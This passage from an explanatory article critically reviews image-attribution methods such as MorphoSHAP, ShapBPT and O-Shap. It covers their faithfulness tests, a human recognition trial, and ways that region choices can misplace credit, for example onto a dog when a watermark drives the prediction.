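Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better, so MorphoSHAP did best on everything here except deletion for galaxies. But its tests add or remove one of its own shapes at each step, and a single shape can cover more than half the picture. The first insertion step may therefore restore the entire object, while a method with smaller units needs many steps to do so. A fair comparison would restore the same area at each step for every method.

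The human trial did control for area. It had 43 participants and used 150 ImageNet photographs. In the first task, people saw a heatmap and the part of the picture it ranked highest, and chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". MorphoSHAP's top shape set the size of the visible part for every method. The share of correct answers was:

| Method | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
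| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| SHAP's rectangles | 81.6% |

Prabhakaran and colleagues report 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 pictures each would give 860. With roughly 220 to 240 trials per method, the two-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be chance. Accuracy differed between methods in an overall test (*p* < 0.01), but they report no pairwise comparisons. They also say MorphoSHAP took the least mental effort because people answered fastest with it, in a median of 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time weren't significant.

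The paper calls this task forward simulation, a term that normally means predicting what a model will do. Here people named the object instead, so the result measures how recognisable the visible parts were, not whether the network relied on them.

In the second task, people saw the original picture, its correct label and all four maps, and picked the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP got 60.1%, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%, which leaves almost nothing for SHAP's rectangles. It is unclear from the paper whether these are shares of trials or of all choices. The preference for MorphoSHAP is large, but these people couldn't check the network either.

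### Do these regions reconcile faithfulness with perception?

There is a reasonable case for using such regions, because every division of a picture is a choice and a rectangular grid is no more neutral than any other, as the ear with zero credit shows. The credit still comes from running the model, so if the watermark in our earlier dog example forms its own region, it will get 0.9 of the score and the dog 0.1, even if the method outlines the dog neatly.

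The outlines, however, come from the picture. Replacing the network with an untrained one would change the credits but not ShapBPT's tree or MorphoSHAP's shapes. A map can therefore look sensible partly for reasons unrelated to the network. Neither human trial included control maps with the same regions but meaningless credits.

The choice of regions can also hide evidence. In MorphoSHAP, anything outside the extracted shapes stays visible in every coalition and can't receive credit. If the watermark fell into this leftover area, the classifier's score would still be 0.9 with every shape hidden, and the remaining 0.1 would all go to the dog's shape. The verbal summary would then name that shape as the main support for a prediction that rested almost entirely on the watermark, and the only warning would be a large base value.

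When shapes are nested, a part's credit can spread to the pixels around it. Suppose a classifier responds only to a dog's ear, and the players are the ear and the whole dog. Either player makes the ear visible, so each gets 1/2. MorphoSHAP's heatmap gives each pixel the total credit of the shapes that contain it, which is 1 on the ear and 1/2 on the rest of the dog, which the classifier ignores. ShapBPT can separate the ear by splitting further, but if the ear and head have the same colour, the budget may run out first, and then the ear's credit spreads over the head.

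An attribution map can highlight the right region without showing whether the classifier relied on its shape or its texture. If a classifier recognises a dog by its fur, a map that outlines the dog suggests that its shape matters. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that MorphoSHAP may work less well when predictions depend mainly on fine textures. An analyst could check for this by filling the dog's outline with a different texture and running the classifier again. If the score collapsed, the outline alone wasn't enough for the classifier to recognise the dog.

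Zhou and colleagues' method, O-Shap, starts from edges in the picture and merges neighbouring regions that get similar scores when the model is given each one alone. The regions therefore partly reflect what the network responds to, but a nose and an ear that matter only together would both score zero alone, just like the background. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a small region counts as a dog, the larger region around it will too. The proof assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores, which may not hold for a neural network.

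On ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's attributions overlapped more with the objects' outlines than SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28), but SHAP scored higher on a measure based on bounding boxes (0.61 against 0.47). In a brain scan, O-Shap's map concentrated on the tumour, while SHAP's spread over the brain. Zhou and colleagues count the more concentrated map as an improvement, but that is true only if the network relied on the tumour.

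Jullum and colleagues suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. For an image, an analyst could compare rectangles with colour-based regions and then split the highest-ranked regions. If the credit stays in the same place, the finding probably doesn't depend on how the analyst divided the image.
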